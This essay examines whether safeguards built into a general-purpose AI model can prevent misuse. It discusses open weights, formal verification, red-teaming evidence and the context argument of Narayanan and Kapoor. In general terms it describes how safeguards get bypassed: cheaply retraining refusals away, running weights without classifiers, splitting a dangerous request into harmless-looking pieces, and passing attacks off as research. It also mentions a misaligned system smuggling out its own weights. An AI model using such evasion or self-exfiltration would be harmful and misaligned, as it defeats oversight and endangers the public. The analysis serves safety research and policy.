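# Whether model-level guarantees can eliminate misuse of general-purpose AI

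## What would it mean to guarantee that a model cannot be misused?

A general-purpose AI model is a trained computer program that can do many tasks its developer did not choose in advance, such as translating a letter, writing software or explaining a point of chemistry. People can use these abilities to cause harm, so developers add safeguards, but there is disagreement about how much safeguards can achieve. Some hold that a developer can build the model itself so that nobody can use it for harm. Others hold that harm depends on who uses the model's output, for what purpose and with what other resources, and that the model often lacks this information. Settling the dispute requires first defining "model", "misuse" and "guarantee".

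### The model, the system and the weights

Today's models are neural networks, webs of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how they are made. The developer first collects and cleans a vast body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers to shape how it responds, which includes teaching it to decline some requests. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

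Most people use a deployed system, which includes the model and everything around it, and never handle the model file itself. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The system also includes the accounts, the monitoring and the staff who deal with abuse.

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which makes the model closed, or publish the weights for download, which makes it open-weight. Publishing the weights lets poorer laboratories study and adapt a model they could not afford to train, but it also ends the developer's control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update of the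 closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

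### What counts as misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the harms AI systems can cause by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake involves no bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The categories can combine; for example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

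Aligning a model does not prevent misuse and may increase the risk of it, because a system that reliably follows instructions is more useful to anyone who gives them, including people who intend harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that future systems aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

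In an everyday case of misuse, a student pastes in an essay question and hands in the answer as her own work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call this non-malicious misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. The student means no harm, the essay is unobjectionable, and a teacher preparing a lesson might send the same request. The definition from Shah and colleagues, who were writing about severe harm, doesn't fit this case well. To cover it, misuse has to mean using a model to cause harm or to break rules.

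At the other extreme, a person with little scientific training asks a model for help growing and spreading a pathogen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help with biological weapons. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus was warning that models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that people could consistently get around the safeguards. Even with help from such a model, a would-be attacker still needs raw materials, living cultures and a way to spread the pathogen, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress are the hard parts.

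A guarantee must be stronger against an attacker trying to start a pandemic than against a student trying to cheat, because a single failure could do far more harm. A school would be delighted with a safeguard that stopped 99 cheats in 100, but that rate would be unacceptable for attempts to start a pandemic.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers and others can place a safeguard at several points between the training data and the victim of misuse. Where they place it largely determines whether it still works when someone runs the weights on a private machine without the rest of the system.

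| Safeguard | How it works | Where it sits | Does it survive when someone runs the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model does not learn it | In the weights | Mostly. A user can still train the model on the missing material or paste it into a request |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline requests judged harmful | In the weights | Only until someone retrains the model, which is cheap |
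| Classifiers | A separate program flags or blocks harmful requests and answers | Around the model | No. The user leaves them out |
| Accounts and access | The provider checks identities, limits who may use what, and bans abusers | Around the model | No. There is no account to check or close |
| Defences in the world | DNA suppliers screen orders; email services scan for phishing | Outside the system | Yes. They work the same whichever model the attacker used, or none |

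Careful selection of training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after release, according to the Singapore Consensus. But *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that a user can restore the missing knowledge through further training or by including it in the prompt. Refusal training is much more fragile. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, cites a study in which undoing it on several of Meta's Llama models cost less than $200, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Removing a filter can require changing only a few lines of code.

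Companies tend to describe safeguards in ways that hide these differences. The Forum defines its subject as "protective measures implemented on frontier models" and includes classifiers and identity checks alongside the filtering of training data. Developers also often refer to a model's safeguards when a classifier does the blocking. A claim that a model has strong protection against biological misuse may therefore be true of the product but false of the weights. Shah and colleagues more carefully list classifiers at the system level.

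One kind of classifier is harder to class as part of the model or part of the system. It reads the model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, rather than the text of a request or an answer. Such a monitor, often a very small program called a probe, depends on the workings of one particular model in a way that a text filter does not. But it is still an addition to the weights, and a person who has downloaded them can run the model without it, so by the test in the table it belongs to the system. A guarantee strictly about the model can rest only on what training has put into the weights.

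### Proofs, bounds and records of failed attacks

Here, a guarantee is a claim that a stated harm will not occur, or will occur with at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions about attackers and context. People may support such claims in very different ways.

The strongest guarantee is a mathematical proof. Researchers are trying to prove that models satisfy given safety conditions, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such proofs assume conditions in use will match those in testing, that nobody had tried them against many kinds of adversary, and that the methods did not scale to large models. Better methods might scale, but a proof would still need an exact statement of what it rules out. "The model never outputs this string of characters" is exact, but nobody can prove that "the model never helps a poisoner" until someone has defined precisely what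 counts as helping.

A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee. Suppose testers draw *n* attacks at random from a fixed collection, independently of one another, and every attack fails. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of all *n* failing would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 failures in a row, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.

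Even a low bound on the success rate of attacks allows misuse if people try often enough. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also assumes that attacks are drawn at random from the testers' collection. Real attackers look for whatever works and share it, and the bound doesn't cover kinds of attack that the collection left out. The attack success rates that developers publish are weaker evidence still, because they only measure how certain attackers did against a certain model in a certain number of attempts. Turning such a rate into a bound requires an assumption about who will attack next.

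Most of the available evidence is a record of failed attacks, which is weaker than either of these. A red team, a group the developer asks to attack its safeguards, tries to extract something dangerous and fails. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer from this that nobody could succeed, because a determined criminal may put in far more effort than the testers did. They propose giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or a deliberately loosened version to attack, and keeping it separate from the people who built them. Failed attacks under these conditions are stronger evidence, though they add that researchers still cannot say well how the difficulty of an attack translates into overall risk. A record of failed attacks can also end abruptly. Clifford notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4, and users found a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards,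 within 24 hours of release.

### Outputs and outcomes

Guarantees differ in what they cover as well as in what supports them. Some cover outputs, such as a guarantee that the model never prints X, while others cover outcomes, such as a guarantee that nobody comes to harm with the model's help. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division between two professions. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. People who work on the safety of advanced AI typically assess the model apart from any application and ask, for instance, whether it will produce instructions for a bomb.

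Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email that tells the recipient a project deadline is near and asks her to click on a link. The text reads like an ordinary office message, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model could therefore satisfy every guarantee about its outputs and still write the email. A model may also violate an output guarantee by printing a dangerous genetic sequence, yet no harm follows because the DNA supplier refuses the order.

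Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these images as an exception to their general case against relying on the model to prevent misuse. A guarantee that a model cannot produce them would be valuable in itself. For other material, the value of an output guarantee depends on how strongly the output is linked to harm, and that link needs a separate argument.

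### The strong claim, and what is left when it gives way

Taken literally, the promise that a model cannot be misused is about outcomes, and it has no exceptions. Written out in full:

**For every user, every sequence of requests, every context and every other tool available, no harm results from use of the model.**

In symbols, the guarantee for a model *M* is ∀*u* ∀*s* ∀*c* ∀*t* ¬Harm(*M*, *u*, *s*, *c*, *t*), where *u* ranges over users, *s* over sequences of requests, *c* over contexts and *t* over sets of other tools. A single counterexample refutes it, and the phishing email is one.

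Hardly anyone defends the claim in this form. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the answer to whether a model can be misused "is always yes". Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the difficulty of robustly preventing misuse as one reason for strict rules on the most capable models. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. O'Keefe (2024), replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends only the modest position that it sometimes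 makes sense to intervene at the level of the model. The current disagreement is over weaker versions of the claim, which can be made by relaxing any "every" in the strong one.

A provider could narrow the claim from *every user* to every user it has vetted. The claim might then be true, if the vetting is good and no vetted user turns malicious or loses a password. But it would be a claim about the system rather than the model, since the weights contain no list of approved customers.

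A guarantee about every sequence of requests can be narrowed to cover only single requests, or only the requests on a fixed list of dangerous questions. For example, testers can check that no single answer contains full instructions for making a particular nerve agent. That does not rule out a patient user assembling the instructions from many answers that each look harmless.

Safety engineers are used to claiming that a system is safe in a fixed context. For example, a model that can only answer questions about parcels on a delivery firm's website, with no access to anything else, may well be safe there. But that model is no longer general-purpose in any useful sense, and a finding that it is safe on one website does not carry over to another.

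The clause about other tools is easy to overlook. Developers sometimes cite tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause serious harm, but these tests use a fixed set of tools. A model that cannot help a novice working alone may greatly help one who also has laboratory software or a second model. Another way to relax the clause is to require only that the model add little to what the other tools already make possible, which is a claim about marginal risk.

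The "no harm" requirement can also be relaxed, either to cover only a short list of named harms or to limit the probability of harm. For example, "The chance that this model contributes to a mass-casualty attack in the next year is below one in a million" would be a substantial guarantee if anyone could support it.

Users can change *M* itself if it is an open-weight model, so the strong claim must also hold for every altered version that anyone could make from the published weights. Casper and colleagues consider this unachievable because enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful alteration sufficiently laborious. The defensible claim is therefore that no version someone could produce with less than a stated amount of data, skill and money will lead to a given kind of harm.

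## Why is safety so often treated as a property of the model?

People who regard safety as intrinsic to a model think the model is safe or unsafe once its training ends, regardless of the user, the context or the other tools available. They treat safety like the melting point of a steel beam, which is the same in every building. Whether the beam is strong enough, by contrast, depends on what it has to hold up.

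Few people say outright that safety is a property of the model, but some come close. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, write that advanced AI "can also eliminate misuse" if its code carries a mathematical proof of safety and its hardware checks that proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are more cautious. They recommend seeking a proved limit on the risk as one line of research among several. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. It aims to make AI "safe by design", with safety properties that people can analyse before deployment.

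Amodei holds a looser version of this view. He thinks that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He leaves out the attacker's skill and laboratory but includes every kind of safeguard, so his claim is more about the developer's responsibility than about the model's weights.

### Assumptions built into testing

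Far more people assume that safety is intrinsic to the model than defend that view, partly because they have to make decisions before the model is released. At that point it has no users, so a red team has to imagine them. The testers ask for a nerve agent recipe, note whether they get one, and report the result as a fact about the model, although it is equally a fact about the users they imagined.

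Capability tests that decide whether a model is released work in a similar way. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version that McDermid and colleagues examined, lists "critical capability levels", such as the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. A model that reaches one of these levels needs extra safeguards. McDermid and colleagues object that a capability is not in itself a hazard, as engineers use the term. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might use them to attack something, to search for signs of cancer or to draw pictures of cats.

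Definitions of a model's safety sometimes depend on context outside the model. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarised them in 2024, place a system at level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources other than AI. The same weights might therefore drop a level if a much more dangerous textbook were published, even though Anthropic attaches the level to the model.

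Research on alignment that survives attack also assumes that safety is a property of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro dismiss training on human ratings as inadequate against adversaries, citing a theorem that a model stays open to attack if training weakens its bad behaviour without removing it. The natural next step, looking for training that does remove it, presupposes that every request has a right response, which the developer could build into the weights if it could be made to withstand attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mostly argues against that idea.

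### Reasons to start with the model

One reason to treat safety as a property of the model is that correcting a fault in the weights corrects it in every application that runs on them, including applications the developer has never heard of. But an unnoticed fault spreads just as widely, and McDermid and colleagues warn that two safeguards built from one underlying model may fail together. A classifier on the provider's servers also reaches every use of a closed model. The argument therefore favours safeguards in the weights only when someone runs the weights without the rest of the system, and that person is free to alter them.

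It is also easier to oversee a few developers than millions of users. After the AI summits in the UK and South Korea, 16 major developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Sector regulators are poorly placed to provide the same oversight. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess AI that plans a ship's voyage, but McDermid and colleagues point out that such agencies lack both the powers and the staff to consider risks beyond their own sector. Amodei's legislative proposals therefore target developers: risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the company, and limits on the pace of development. This is a good reason to regulate developers, but it does not show that safety is a property of the model's weights, because a regulator can also order a developer to monitor accounts.

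Another argument is that some harms are too large to leave to later defences. Regulators can let firms release most products, watch what happens and correct any problems. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that this cycle fails for advanced AI because serious harm can begin during development. He is mainly worried about AI that escapes control, but misuse raises the same problem if someone steals the weights before release.

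The scale of the harm also raises the standard a safeguard has to meet. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while tests of AI models have found jailbreaks succeeding tens of percent of the time. They add that even this failure rate might be tolerable in some uses, though nobody can judge whether it is from the model alone.

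The best argument for the intrinsic view concerns capabilities that a model lacks. A model that cannot design a pathogen cannot design one for anyone, so it does not have to tell a terrorist from a vaccine researcher. This avoids the problem of context, provided that the developer can leave the capability out and nobody can put it back. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. A safety case of this kind has to show that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome "in any realistic setting", and McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong argument for this without understanding what the model's millions or billions of weights do.

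### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposals replace testing with proof. Tegmark and Omohundro note that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is easy, and one widely used checker is only 300 lines of code. They therefore propose that AI programs come with proofs that the programs meet stated requirements, and that hardware run only programs with such proofs.

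They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design program would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof before they would operate. Clever prompts would not help the terrorists, because no prompt can make a program do what it provably cannot do.

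Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. This argument is sound for a computer with an exact description. But it doesn't show how to describe a city or a poisoner, and a proof covers only what the description includes.

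Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes both Tegmark and Omohundro, address this gap with a scheme in three parts. One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically what each output would lead to. Here it relates molecular structures to disease. Without it, a proof can connect inputs to outputs but never to outcomes.
2. A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable. Here the service must reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accept beneficial ones.
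3. A **verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. Here it must show, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

Experts may be unsure which world model is right, so the verifier can use a set of them, *W*. The system may then release an output *a* only if P_w(harm | *a*) ≤ ε for every *w* in *W*, where ε is the highest acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three grades strong enough. Automated red teaming reaches grade 4 or 5.

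Dalrymple and colleagues define this guarantee as covering an AI agent together with other hardware and software, so it is not strictly a guarantee about the model. They accept an agent whose workings nobody understands, as long as the verifier has to approve what it produces. Anyone who runs the weights alone avoids the verifier, just as they would avoid a classifier.

To close this gap, Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only code with a valid proof. They admit that malicious people can currently run open models on any hardware they can get. Their promise to eliminate misuse therefore depends on controlling the world's powerful computers. They also expect that the programs carrying these proofs will generally not be neural networks, so the promise hardly applies to today's models.

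### What a proof against misuse would need

Safe behavior is hard even to specify for a general-purpose chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. That version would also permit the phishing email about a project deadline.

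The world model also has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the output to be safe under all of them. This works well for a self-driving car, which can leave room for a pedestrian to step either way. For a general-purpose AI, if the set includes trying to poison someone, the verifier must block any chemistry lesson that could help. If the set excludes this, the proof no longer covers such misuse. A provider could instead estimate how many users are malicious and limit the average risk, but that number depends on who the customers are and can change overnight.

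The method is much more promising where an output is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make smallpox gives the same protection whoever the customer is. But the proof is only as reliable as its biological assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

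They give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of *n* steps, a plan proved safe will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Small chances of error therefore accumulate over a long plan, just as small chances of success accumulate over many attacks. Attackers make this worse because they look for places where the model is wrong.

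### The critics and their answers

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares these hopes with what engineers have achieved. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification, the mathematical checking of software against a specification, to rule out certain faults in the landing software. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

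Biology is even further from this kind of treatment. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, while predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

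Dickson adds that better science would not tell someone building a world model for a chatbot whose minds to include, because a user may post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context. A customer who receives a proof that a chatbot is safe also cannot check that the proof describes the program they are connected to.

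A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human being. The reply is fair for a fixed list of known pathogens, but it doesn't apply to their more ambitious example, in which the system must reject anything that could help to produce a pathogen, including one nobody has seen before.

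Dalrymple and colleagues give two further answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. That is an advantage over a red team's unstated guesses. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. This argument may hold for an AI acting alone, but it is much weaker for misuse, because a person can supply the knowledge the AI lacks and try again after each failure.

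*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that individual cases can contain more information than a sound verification system can handle, however much computing power it has. Supporters can answer that they don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design programs that are easy to verify. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace neural networks with ordinary code.

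### What has changed since 2025

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that quantitative and formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems would behave. Since then, proving things about software has become much easier. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how the company Harmonic used its AI agent to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic on large numbers and to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical on a large scale, but warns that verification cannot remove every risk.

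World models have advanced too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods for learning world models whose error can be measured. But Yu warns in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that accurate prediction does not establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions.

The change is clearest in Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple originally led. It began in 2024 in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so fast that there was little point in paying for specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

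In May 2026 Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

A firewall is a good use of proof, but it only has to protect one system from outside threats. A proof against misuse requires a description of everything that an AI system might help someone damage, and faster theorem proving does little to help with that description. Ammann expects that, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents, in that a proof can restrict an agent's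 actions but can't stop its words from deceiving or manipulating.

### Upstream and downstream

Safety engineers have long been wary of declaring a component safe by itself. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats accuracy as a property a sensor can have on its own, but calls safety "largely meaningful in a system context". McDermid and colleagues call the engineers' approach "downstream" safety and the AI developers' focus on the model "upstream" safety. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because it handles frail people who may move unexpectedly. In a factory, the most important safeguard on the same robot may be a switch that lets maintenance staff turn off its autonomy.

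Some engineering standards allow firms to analyse a part before anyone knows where it will be used. One of the three authors advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might put one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Covering all these arrangements was harder than analysing a single car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, and nobody can list them all.

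McDermid and colleagues think upstream work pays too little attention to how particular harms happen, and to arranging safeguards so that one failure cannot defeat them all. They also see weaknesses downstream, where engineers still do much of their analysis by hand. This is far too slow for general-purpose AI, and engineers can learn from AI developers' constant testing of what models can do. The two groups could combine their work in a layered safety case, in which evidence about the model supports an argument about the whole system.

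In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should pursue "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". In a self-driving car, engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted part and have separate software check what it does. When AI provides most of a product, developers tend to rely on making the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a mistake, because training cannot remove a huge number of defects that are each rare. They also point out that serious harm may involve no defect. For example, an AI research assistant that helps someone make a biological weapon may be working as its designers intended.

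Their alternative is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. They concede that for an assistant that handles any office task, correct behaviour is hard to specify or check, and that the checker will probably be another AI. Systems engineering starts from a known use, which a chatbot open to the public doesn't have. People keep returning to the model largely because it is the one thing they can examine when nobody can say what the context will be.

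A firm that builds a specific product can supply the missing context. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial with a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to put a purchased AI model into its robots. In normal engineering practice, such a company must justify the safety of its own product, but it may draw on the supplier's safety case and add protections where that case falls short. The team investigated whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's published safety case in this way. That case concerns models that scheme against their developers, but a supplier could also use a safety case to pass on evidence about misuse.

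When someone uses a chatbot directly to plan a fraud, no intermediary like RobotCorp is involved. For such uses, McDermid and colleagues look to the new national AI regulators, which would also advise the sector regulators on products built with general-purpose models.

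## Can a model tell a harmful request from a harmless one?

Testers can examine a model before it has any users, but much of what makes a request harmful lies with the user. In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this defeats most attempts to build protection against misuse into the model. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on its context, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
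2. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep that context from it.
3. A model can respond only to the information it receives, so it must treat a malicious request like an honest request for the same thing.
4. Refusing both would block too many legitimate uses.

If all four hold, a useful model will help with both requests, and the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

The first example is a phishing email about a project deadline. The fraudster needs just an ordinary work email from the model, so the only way to make a model refuse phishing is to make it refuse to write emails for anyone, including marketing departments.

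In the second example, from biology, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions about the practical work would concern synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could be guaranteed never to help such a person only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering.

The third is misleading news. Even if a developer built a model that never wrote anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. This may even work better than spreading falsehoods. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

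The biology example is the weakest of the three. The email and the news summary are ordinary text, whoever asks for them. Most of the bioterrorist's questions are ordinary too, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask a few of them, such as how to make a particular virus spread more easily. A model that refused only those few might still hinder him.

All three examples involve misuse that breaks no safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that jailbreaks may be fixable, and they don't regard red teaming or alignment as useless. But they argue that a model whose refusal training no jailbreak could defeat would still write the email.

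### The exceptions and a correction

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces. In both cases, the model can detect the problem from the output alone, without information about the user.

They originally listed a third exception, intimate images of people who have not consented to them, but corrected this in a footnote after a reader pointed out the mistake. A model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, so it can refuse non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images. The rule about missing context therefore applies here too.

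But many developers do refuse all requests for nudes. In the same footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile trade-off, which developers can try to enforce in the model itself, at least if it is closed. They think refusing to write emails at all would be hard to justify. So the first three premises can hold in a field while the fourth fails. When a model can't separate honest requests from malicious ones, the developer still has to decide whether to refuse them all, based on how much harm the refusals prevent and how much honest users lose.

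### The argument in numbers

Suppose a rule refuses each text *t* with probability *r*(*t*). The share of a group's requests that it refuses is the average of *r* over the texts that group sends. If malicious and honest users send the same texts in the same proportions, the rule must refuse the same share of each group's requests. This is true of every rule that depends only on the text, so a more intelligent model would do no better.

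In practice the two groups' texts usually differ a little. Let *D* be the share of malicious requests that a rule refuses (detection) and *F* the share of honest ones (false alarms). Then

*D* − *F* ≤ ½ Σ |*P*ₘ(*t*) − *P*ₕ(*t*)|

where the sum runs over all texts, and *P*ₘ(*t*) and *P*ₕ(*t*) are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest request consist of text *t*. The right-hand side is 0 if the two groups write identically and 1 if they have no text in common. How large it is in a given field is a question of fact. But malicious users can make it smaller by copying the way honest people write.

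Malicious requests are also rare, which makes the problem harder. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests to write emails, 100 of them from fraudsters, and wants to stop 90 of those 100.

| What the model has to go on | Fraudulent requests refused | Honest requests refused | Honest refusals per fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the texts are identical | 90 | 899,910 | 9,999 |
| A usable signal, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |

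When the texts are identical, the provider has to refuse about 900,000 honest requests. The good signal in the second row cuts that number by nearly 99%, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the people refused are fraudsters. For half of the refusals to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on the last column. If a refusal costs an honest user 50 cents' worth of time, then without a signal the provider should refuse only if stopping one fraudulent email prevents at least about $5,000 of harm. With the signal, the minimum is about $56. Stopping the email may prevent much less harm than the fraud causes, because a fraudster who is refused can write the email himself. For a request that might lead to a pandemic, the harm could be so large that refusing many thousands of honest users to stop one attacker would be worthwhile.

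### Is safety sometimes a model property?

In a May 2024 reply, O'Keefe wrote that the essay made some important points but was wrong on others. He argued that developers can sometimes improve safety by intervening directly on the model, that other measures belong in the system or in the setting where people use it, and that working out which is best takes skill. He thought blanket statements ruling out either kind of measure were unhelpful.

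This is a good objection to the essay's title, but it doesn't refute most of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions and endorse one blanket refusal. The two sides still disagree about how common such cases are, and neither can settle that in general.

Readers who commented on the essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology raised related objections. One thought the essay confused the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot pose a safety problem at all. Only the first claim follows from the argument about context. Another reader, a law teacher, pointed out that societies regulate the safety of planes and drugs in great detail, even though people can use any technology for bad ends. The same reader noted that these rules mostly concern ordinary or slightly careless use. They are therefore a much better precedent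 for making models less prone to accidents than for making them impossible to misuse.

A third reader suggested that a developer can train context into a model built for one use or one kind of user. This works to some extent. A model built to answer patients' questions about their prescriptions could decline to write any emails, and nobody would mind. But this approach gives up the generality that creates the problem.

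### Refusing a whole field

The strongest reply is that the most dangerous fields may be narrow enough to refuse outright. Far fewer people need help with virology than with writing emails. Anthropic has tried this at scale with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable model.

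Anthropic agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, and for similar reasons. It points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Anthropic concludes that the model should refuse, because it thinks the harm could be catastrophic.

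In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could answer worries about bioterrorism by saying that information on making pathogens was readily available on the internet. Two years later, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If Anthropic is right, each refusal prevents more harm than it used to, which makes a blanket refusal easier to justify.

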